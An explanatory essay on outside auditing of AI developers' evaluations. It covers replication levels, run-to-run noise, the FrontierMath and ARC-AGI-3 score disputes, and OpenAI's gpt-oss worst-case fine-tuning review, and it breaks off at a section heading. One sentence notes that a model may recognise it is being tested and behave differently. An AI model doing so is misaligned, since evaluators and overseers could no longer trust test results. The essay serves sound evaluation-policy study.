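# Whether Outside Auditors Can Re-run the Tests That AI Developers Design

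## What it means to repeat a developer's test

AI developers test their models before releasing them. Some of these tests, which are usually called "evaluations", measure ordinary usefulness, such as skill at writing code, and others assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Most evaluations of a new model are developer-run, meaning that the company that trained the model designs, runs and scores them. The company then publishes a summary, usually in a document called a system card.

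Outsiders who read a developer's summary of its tests have to take much of it on trust. The same problem arises when a car maker measures its own engines' emissions, a company keeps its own accounts, or a prosecutor relies on software whose code the defence has never seen. In each of these fields, people have argued that someone else should be able to repeat the work. For AI, "repeating a test" can mean several different activities, which reveal different errors.

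### How a developer builds a test

Because a developer cannot test its model's ability to carry out a cyberattack on a real target, it uses substitute tasks. These are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text on a deliberately vulnerable computer. Software called a harness gives the model its tasks and tools and records the results. The harness also determines whether the model can run commands, how long it may work, and how many times it may try.

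The developer must then decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training to get a model's best performance on a test. Too little elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes this danger for outside evaluators. Next, the developer must decide how to score the answers. A program can check whether the model found the right text, but a long answer about laboratory procedure needs a human expert or, increasingly, a second language model with a marking scheme.

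The final component is the pass mark, which connects the score to a decision. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms build the most advanced models, describes a two-stage process. Internal teams first assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold linked to severe harm. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. A developer whose model scores on the safe side of the mark therefore skips the second stage.

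Each of these choices can change the score without anyone falsifying anything. The score drops if the tasks are harder, the harness is clumsy, or the test uses an early checkpoint (a version of the model saved at a particular point in training). Design control is the power to choose the tasks, settings, scoring rule, pass mark and timing, and in a developer-run evaluation the developer has all of it.

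### Five levels of outside checking

An outsider can check a developer's test at five levels: reading the report, re-scoring the stored outputs, re-running the test, re-running it with changed settings, and conducting an independent evaluation. Reading the report takes the least effort. A reader can notice that the conclusion goes further than the results support, or that the tasks have little to do with the claim, but how much a reader notices depends on what the developer published. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks on the results. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that details of how developers reached their results can be scant.

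A reviewer who reads the full task specifications and marking schemes, rather than only the published summary, can carry out a methodology review, which judges how a test was designed and interpreted without repeating it. The review mainly examines construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers claim it measures. The Frontier Model Forum's report gives examples of where this can fail. Questions about pathogens may test general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and capture-the-flag exercises may test puzzle-solving rather than real offensive skill. Re-running the tests would not expose either fault. However, the Forum concedes that a reviewer who works only from documents cannot catch errors that emerge when the software runs.

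The second level is re-scoring, in which the checker grades the stored outputs of the earlier test again. This requires the transcripts and the scoring rule but no access to the model, and it can expose a faulty or biased grader. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that full transcripts can show whether a poor score reflects a real limit or inadequate testing. For example, a model that refused a task may still have been able to do it. Transcripts can also contain hazardous detail, so they propose redaction and confidentiality agreements. The checker still depends on the developer for a complete set of transcripts.

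In a re-run, the checker repeats the test with the same tasks, prompts, settings and scoring on the same or a near-identical model. This can reveal a bug, a lucky run, or a developer that ran the test several times and published the result it liked best. The checker needs considerable access: the tasks, the harness, the exact settings, computing power and the model itself. Developers replace their models often, so Charnock and colleagues stress stable access, which means the checker can keep using the same version after an update replaces it. Without that, a checker who gets a different number cannot tell whether the first test was wrong or the model has changed.

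A re-run with changed settings keeps the tasks and the scoring but alters the prompts, the tools, the time limit or the number of attempts. It shows whether the result holds only under the developer's chosen conditions, and especially whether the elicitation was too weak. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly says that scoring should always stay the same across a comparison, but that prompts and settings may vary when the aim is to learn the most a model can do. A checker doing this kind of re-run needs permission to alter the set-up, and may also need a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

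In an independent evaluation, the outside checker chooses the tasks and methods. Only this kind of test lets the checker replace a bad measure with a better one, or look for a danger the developer never considered. The checker may need fewer of the developer's secrets than for a re-run, because the developer's tasks and marking scheme no longer matter. Time matters much more. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release and narrowed its assessment.

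Re-running a developer's test is useful even when an outsider has also done an independent evaluation. If the independent evaluation uses different tasks and a different harness and gets a different result, nobody can tell from the two results alone whether the developer made a mistake. A re-run changes as little as possible, so a large discrepancy points to a specific cause. With either method, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

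### The industry's own division

The Forum sorts outside assessments by purpose. In confirmation, outside assessors check whether the developer did its own assessment properly and whether the conclusions follow. This covers re-runs (which the Forum calls replication testing), methodology reviews, and "holistic" reviews of the reasoning that leads from results to a safety claim. In robustness assessments, they test the same safety claims by different methods, including deliberately trying to break the safeguards. In supplementation, outside experts design or carry out tests for a developer that lacks the knowledge or staff.

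Supplementation is useful, but it is hard to count as a check. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as less about evaluating safety claims than about adding expertise and capacity. A company that says it "worked with third parties" may mean any of the three. A re-run with changed settings doesn't fit clearly into any of them, since it uses the developer's tasks but changes the method.

The Forum says assessors might repeat a whole suite when the risks are high, but more commonly they pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They may find implementation errors in the original test, a model that reacts strongly to small changes of wording, an unrecognised bias in the scoring method, or an effect of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The Forum writes that replication "often reveals subtle but important issues",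 but it gives no cases or figures, so the claim rests on its members' experience.

It also gives reasons a re-run can fail. Comprehensive replication takes time and computing power. Assessors may need a near-identical model and complete documentation, from exact prompts to marking schemes, which the Forum calls difficult to achieve. Some techniques would reveal dangerous information or trade secrets if disclosed, or depend on infrastructure the developer cannot securely share. The models' output also varies between runs.

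Some of these obstacles are easier to remove than others. Developers are largely responsible for missing documentation, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks for reports that let other evaluators replicate a test where feasible. Secrecy is a more serious objection, but some arrangements remain possible. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit internal tests to third-party runners, who would keep the test private and distribute the results. Charnock and colleagues point to supervised document rooms, temporary accounts and interfaces that leave the model on the developer's servers. Cost is a reason to repeat a few important tests instead of all of them. Variation between runs would remain even if developers cooperated fully.

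### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives its model 100 dangerous tasks, having decided in advance that a score of 20 or more will require extra safeguards. The model solves 18, and the developer prepares to release it without those safeguards. An outside auditor then repeats the test with the same model, tasks, harness and scoring, and the model solves 23.

The decision has flipped, but has the checker found an error? The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far two such scores drift apart by luck, is at most

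√(0.18 × 0.82 / 100 + 0.23 × 0.77 / 100) ≈ 0.057,

or about 5.7 percentage points. The observed gap of 5 points is smaller than one standard error. By this calculation, two identical runs would differ by five tasks or more about four times in ten. If the model's true success rate were exactly 20 per cent, a single run would still come out below the mark about 46 times in 100.

The formula gives an upper limit because it treats every task as equally uncertain. In a real test, the model solves some tasks every time and others never, and those tasks add nothing to the variation. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one model passed 15 of 32 test points in all five identical runs, failed one in all five, and passed the other 16 in only some runs. Suppose that in the invented case the model never solves 60 of the tasks, always solves 10, and has a one-in-three chance on each of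 the remaining 30. The standard error of the difference falls to about 3.7 points, but about one pair of runs in five would still differ by five points or more.

Measurements on real systems suggest that the example is ordinary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. For each combination, the best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory fixes a model's output, did not remove the variation. The runs diverged within the first few per cent of the model's text, and small differences then grew into different strategies. Scores on a suite of 100 similar tasks would vary more, because they average over fewer tasks.

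The amount of noise depends on the test. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests models on particle physics software, repeated its suite five times for ten model set-ups and found that average scores barely changed. Even so, the number of tasks one set-up passed varied between runs by up to three out of 28.

More runs make smaller differences detectable, but halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports from Bjarnason and colleagues' analysis that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. In the invented case, the two runs together put the success rate at 20.5 per cent, give or take nearly 3 points, and the fair conclusion is that the model is close to the threshold. Neither party has shown the other to be wrong. They lack a rule, fixed beforehand, on how many runs to make and what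 to do when the results straddle the threshold. That rule is part of the test's design, so an auditor who can only repeat the test cannot supply it.

Suppose another tester keeps the 100 tasks but gives the model better software tools, and it solves 41. That is 18 points above the checker's result, or nearly three standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation. A checker who faithfully repeated the original test fifty times would get a very precise estimate of what the model can do with the poorer tools, but would not discover that better tools raise its score.

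The developer could reply that it set the threshold at 20 for its own harness, and that a stronger harness may call for a different threshold. This is reasonable if the score is used only to compare one model with the next. It is much weaker if the developer claims that the model cannot do dangerous things, because an attacker can use the better tools. The dispute is then about what the test was for, which further runs will not settle.

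### Permission, and two kinds of right

Outside checkers currently work mostly with developers' permission. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers typically grant access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI describes itself as "inviting external experts" to test its models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

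The companies' published promises did little to change this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies that twelve developers had at the time. On third-party replication of capability tests, Anthropic scored highest with 50 per cent and OpenAI came second with 25 per cent, but both companies kept discretion over outside involvement. All twelve scored zero on a commitment to let outsiders write their findings independently and without suppression. The study measured only written commitments, so a company might do better in practice. Even then, it could stop without breaking a promise, so outside replication would still depend on its permission.

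A right to check a developer's tests would let outside auditors insist on doing so even if the developer would rather refuse. To be useful, the right would need to set out who may check, when, with what access, and what they may publish. The EU's AI Act already provides for the European Commission to obtain access to models, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) has commented on draft rules that specify the extent of that access.

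A right to repeat a test is also separate from a right to design one. In the invented case, an auditor with only a right to repeat gets the score of 23, and the developer keeps control of the design. Getting the score of 41 requires at least a right to change the settings, and replacing the tasks requires more than that. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the measures and criteria themselves, not merely validate an approach the company selected. The developer could still run its own test alongside the auditor's, so it need only lose the final say.

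### Three arguments for outside control

The argument from fairness comes from fact-finding procedures, of which the criminal trial is the clearest example. When one side relies on a test, the other side should have a real chance to examine it, because the side that built the test knows its weak points and has little reason to mention them. This supports a right to repeat the test and to have access to whatever that requires. The argument is most persuasive when a particular person stands to lose something from a particular result. The release of an AI model has no defendant, so anyone who applies the argument there has to say who the other side is and who may act on its behalf.

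Financial auditing offers a different route, in which a company runs its own checks and an outside professional inspects them on behalf of people who cannot look for themselves. The auditor also repeats some of the company's procedures, which auditors call reperformance. Brundage and colleagues rely heavily on the comparison between AI auditing and financial auditing. But financial auditors work to established standards, and the journalist Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. Without one, an auditor may end up confirming only that the company followed its own method. This applies even to an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access to some internal models, data and staff.

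The score of 41 illustrates the argument from validity. A result can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing, so anyone who wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs some control over the test's design. Giving outsiders that control is also risky, because they can design bad tests too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outside methods vary in quality and that few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. It concludes that developers should choose their assessors carefully. That addresses the concern about competence, but it still lets companies choose their own assessors.

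## FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3: the same benchmark, different scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. Outside organisations write the tasks for many well-known benchmarks, but a model's developer may still run the benchmark itself and announce the score. FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, have each produced very different scores for what looked like the same model. Neither is a safety test, but the organisations behind them have published enough detail to explain most of the differences.

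### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

The research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch has published only a handful of them. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model may run Python code, and it must submit a short program that returns its answer. The answer is usually a large number or a complicated expression, so software can check it and a model is very unlikely to guess it.

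OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and many of the contributing mathematicians did not know the details of the arrangement. After they and others raised concerns, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

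Because of the restriction on sharing, only Epoch and OpenAI could repeat a FrontierMath test without permission. Although Epoch controlled the design of the problems, any other evaluator needed OpenAI's permission to use them, and might be testing OpenAI's own models.

### The two o3 scores

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024. According to a machine transcript, Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said that all other models scored below 2 per cent on FrontierMath. He said o3 scored over 25 per cent in "aggressive test time settings", meaning that it used an unusually large amount of computing power on each problem. Epoch had not run this test. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but he said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the held-out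 problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch tested it within days. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the model had done worse than OpenAI first stated, and press accounts put Epoch's score at around 10 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, it may have allowed more computing, and it ran the test on a different selection of problems. The model had also changed between the two tests.

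OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, that the model had changed. ARC Prize tested both versions. According to its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had tuned the released o3 for chat and other products, and did not offer customers as much computing as the December version had used. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the December version scored 76 per cent at the lower of two computing levels. The released version scored 41 per cent at low reasoning effort and 53 per cent at medium. This drop is a poor guide to how the versions compare in mathematics, however, because OpenAI had trained the December version on 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

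The computing budget is a better-supported explanation. OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score for o3 on FrontierMath, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that this lower score matched the one Epoch later found. If both of OpenAI's scores came from the same model and the same problems, the extra computing, or the way OpenAI combined several attempts, accounts for most of the gap. ARC Prize saw a similar but smaller effect when it tested the December model. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the score rose from 75.7 per cent with 6 samples per puzzle to 87.5 per cent with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computing.

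Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much its harness contributed, but the company's figures for a smaller model, o3-mini, show that the effect can be large. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini scored 39 per cent with an open-source harness and 61 per cent with OpenAI's internal tools. On FrontierMath, the company reported a provisional score of over 32 per cent when it prompted o3-mini to use Python, while Epoch's own test gave 11 per cent. Access to Python probably does not explain the difference, because Epoch's harness, at least as Epoch later described it, also lets the model run Python.

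The difference in problems cannot explain the whole gap either. OpenAI used a version with 180 problems, and Epoch used a later one with 290. A score of 25 per cent on the 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the later version contained all the earlier problems, a model that solved the same 45 and failed every new one would still score about 15.5 per cent. Epoch made ten problems public around that time and left them out of the 290. Even if the model had solved all ten as part of its 45, it would still score about 12 per cent.

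Epoch tested a different model, with a different harness, budget and set of problems, so its result did not show that OpenAI's was false. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the December test, because the company never released the model it had tested and did not publish its harness or exact settings. An outsider with the necessary access might well have got 25 per cent again. That would have confirmed the score, but customers would have learned little from it about the model they were going to get.

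### What the held-out problems were for

A developer that has a benchmark's questions and answers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. The model may then recall answers instead of working them out, and a re-run will reproduce the inflated score. To detect this, an evaluator can withhold some problems from the developer. If the model does much better on the problems the developer has seen than on equally hard withheld ones, it has probably memorized answers.

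OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train on FrontierMath. thezvi's *o3 oh my* quotes an OpenAI researcher who described the problems as "held-out" in December 2024. He can only have meant that OpenAI kept them out of training, since the company had the solutions to most of them. Epoch's held-out set was a way to check this without relying on OpenAI's word.

OpenAI still had extensive access when Epoch tested a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the company had all 290 problem statements and 237 of the solutions for Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark. For Tier 4, the hardest part, it had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions and had not seen the other 20. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25 per cent of the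 problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of those it had not seen. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had also done better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, solving 50 per cent of them and 18 per cent of the others. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concluded that there was no evidence of over-fitting.

These results are evidence against a large leak, but a smaller one would easily go unnoticed. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 percentage points, so a leak that raised the score by 10 points would usually go undetected. In Tier 4, the held-out problems may have been easier, which would hide a leak. OpenAI also had the statements of the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 and could in principle have worked out the answers.

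### Errors that repetition could not find

Keeping test problems private does not protect against errors in the answer key. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) reported 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. The model solved 29 per cent of them in a single run and 46 per cent at least once in 32 runs, by which point further runs were adding very little. Epoch then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

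Epoch combined these runs with those of other models and found that 57 per cent of the problems had been solved at least once. It estimated that this figure would level off below 70 per cent. Epoch had originally thought that 7 per cent of the problems were faulty, but it allowed for 10 per cent to be cautious and concluded that the remaining 20 per cent were probably too hard for the models of the time.

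In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147, or 42 per cent of the original 350. Some of the problems that had looked too hard in October may have been impossible to answer correctly. Epoch could have run GPT-5 many more times without discovering this, because every run used the same problem statements and answer key.

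Epoch made smaller corrections in January 2026. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One was in the grading software, so Epoch re-scored the stored answers. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch had to correct it and re-run the problem on every model that had scored over 10 per cent. Epoch also found a mistake in one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but the grader had marked them wrong.

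The June correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements. The faulty version was fairly good for comparing models but much worse for judging how much mathematics they could do. The same kind of error would be more serious in a safety test with a pass mark. A wrong answer key lowers the score, so a dangerous model could be rated safe, and an auditor who repeated the test would get the same result.

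### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

With ARC-AGI-3, the outside organisation ran both tests itself, on the same model. The benchmark consists of turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid. A player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Scores depend partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people ARC Prize recruited from the general public.

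GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to ARC Prize's harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once this exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise conversations that get too long, which the company calls compaction. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Here the developer re-ran an outsider's test with changed settings, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

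When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, it used two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on its semi-private games and the cost of each run, rounded below to the nearest thousand dollars:

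| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

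Headlines usually compare the best score on each harness, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, but those scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort on both, the gap is 35.9 points. Astra scored far higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort, so the harness mattered more than the reasoning setting.

Reporters then compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7. That is still a very large improvement, but the headlines credited the new model with a gain that came partly from the software around it.

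ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. If each company supplied its own software, a difference in scores could come from either the model or the software. The model has access to all the information needed to solve a game and has to decide what to remember. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

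OpenAI argues for keeping a model's earlier reasoning because its models learned to work with that reasoning in view, and customers use them that way. On this argument, a harness that discards the reasoning handicaps the models in a way that ordinary use would not. The comparison with people arguably favours OpenAI as well, since human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. But ARC Prize cannot inspect the reasoning that a model carries from one move to the next. Every Astra score with the Provider Adapter is also above 96 per cent, which leaves little room to show that another model is better.

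Which measure is fair depends on the claim. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from several companies, while the Provider Adapter is better for judging what Astra can do, because it uses features available to OpenAI's customers. Even the Provider Adapter result may not show the most a model can do. When ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, the model built its own maze solvers and planning tools.

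ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, and its testing software is open to anyone. But repeating the runs is expensive. The twelve in the table cost nearly $360,000.

### Taking measurement away from the companies

The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies stop measuring the scores they publish with a new model. Its main evidence is how often they change their methods. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic used 489 of the 500 problems for one model and all of them for the next. It later averaged its scores over 5 runs, then 25, then 5 again. OpenAI used 477 of the problems. Readers still compare these scores as though they came from the same test.

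Under the proposal, a company would give an outside organisation access to a checkpoint at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted. The organisation would run them by a standard method and commit to publishing the results at launch. A company that preferred its own harness could get a second score using that harness, alongside the standard score. The essay's model is Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997. Car makers first attacked its tests as too severe, but they now take part because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP also revises its tests, but it documents the changes and states that ratings from different periods can't be compared.

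A standard score published beside OpenAI's 25 per cent for o3 would have shown readers in December 2024 how much the result depended on the settings. ARC Prize's two scores for Astra are close to what the essay recommends. But outside measurement would not have caught FrontierMath's errors, since Epoch was already an outside organisation and the errors were in its own test.

Outside evaluators also make mistakes. Epoch meant to use GPT-5's high reasoning setting for its 32 runs, but a bug set it to medium. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and it generally counted those as wrong. Outsiders know about both cases because Epoch reported them. An organisation that took over measurement from the companies would need to be as open about its own faults, and someone else would need a way to check its work.

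### Leaked tasks and trusted holders

A common and valid objection to outside re-runs is that every additional copy of a test makes a leak more likely, and a leaked test soon measures what models have memorized. ARC Prize says that OpenAI did not train the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI, but it thinks some indirect exposure was likely because the tasks were public. Running a private test exposes it too when the model is on its developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send the questions there. To avoid this with V3.2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Epoch ran it on another firm's servers, which was possible only because DeepSeek lets others host its models. Those servers produced so many errors that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems instead, which made the score less precise.

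A trusted organisation can hold the tasks, run the test and publish only the scores, as Epoch and ARC Prize both do. But secrecy also keeps out people who might notice mistakes. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that the public has little idea what a higher score means because it cannot see the problems. FrontierMath's errors lasted about 19 months before the June correction. A holder of secret tasks therefore needs both secure storage and outside specialists who can inspect the tasks in confidence.

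Some tests avoid the problem because there is no answer to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Every model gets $300 per problem. Astra scored 3 per cent, or about two problems. Few dangerous abilities can be tested with this kind of proof, so most safety tests will still need hidden tasks.

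The objection is weakest when an auditor simply re-runs a developer's own test. The developer already has the tasks and the answers, so it learns nothing new from the re-run. The tasks could still reach competitors or the public, but the auditor can reduce that risk by working on the developer's servers and signing a confidentiality agreement. Running one company's private tests on its rivals' models, which the essay also proposes, carries more risk because the questions may pass through the rivals' servers. If the worry is that the developer has trained on the test, someone else has to write problems the developer has never seen, because a re-run with the same tasks will not settle the question.

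## Outside reviews of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, 2025–2026

Safety tests are harder for outsiders to repeat than mathematics benchmarks, partly because the tests may depend on a model version that the developer never releases. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both opened some of their safety testing to outsiders, who mostly reviewed the evidence or ran different tests instead of repeating the originals.

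### Reviewing the gpt-oss tests

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. An attacker can fine-tune a model to stop it refusing harmful requests or to make it better at a dangerous task, and OpenAI cannot take back a downloaded copy. Tests of the released version alone would have missed this danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the tests, proposed estimating the worst case by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in the risky areas.

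OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company simulated a skilled attacker with plenty of data and computing power. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, then trained one version further on biology and another on cybersecurity. It tested whether either version would reach "High" capability, a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither did.

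OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to assess this method: METR (a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models), SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI said it wanted a review rather than a repetition because the fine-tuning took so many resources and few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for it. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and test software, and they could question its authors for an hour. They also saw results from OpenAI's earlier trial of the method on o4-mini, one of its existing models. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI then took the recommendations into account when it ran the gpt-oss-120b experiments. The reviewers could therefore improve the test before OpenAI relied on it, which would not have been possible if they had only repeated a finished test.

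OpenAI limited what the outside reviewers could recommend. Suggestions had to concern better elicitation or extra tests, relate to catastrophic risk, and be achievable within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing it.

According to the model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked highly urgent. METR says OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table lists eight. The counts probably differ because METR considered its request for clear criteria for rating a model High only partly met. OpenAI followed five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation, but only two of its six suggestions for additional tests.

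Some of the most useful advice concerned ProtocolQA, a test that asks a model to correct mistakes in published laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the company's three other biology tests, but not on this one. METR concluded that a model's rating could depend heavily on ProtocolQA and asked for checks on the test's reliability. An earlier version had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and re-ran it on all the models. OpenAI also introduced a similar test based on procedures that are not available online, which models were unlikely to have seen in training.

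OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and published its reasons. The first was to let the model attempt every task several times and keep the best answer. OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little gain from doing it throughout. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided information that no other test did. The third was to estimate how far an open model could supply answers that a closed model refuses to give. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused the harmless substitute tasks in its tests, so the estimate would reveal little. The first refusal is the hardest to defend, because OpenAI had only partly run the experiments whose results it was predicting.

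The reviewers learned much less about how OpenAI decides whether a model has High capability. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it makes a "holistic" judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them, or how it had registered them. Without that information, a reviewer can say whether a test was thorough but cannot confirm that the company drew the right conclusion from the score.

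OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the draft paper and the published one because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The comparison concerned the criteria for High capability, the subject of the urgent request that OpenAI had met only in part. OpenAI has since published extracts from its contracts with assessors, which require them to get its written approval before publishing and treat the output of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says payment never depends on their results.

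### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

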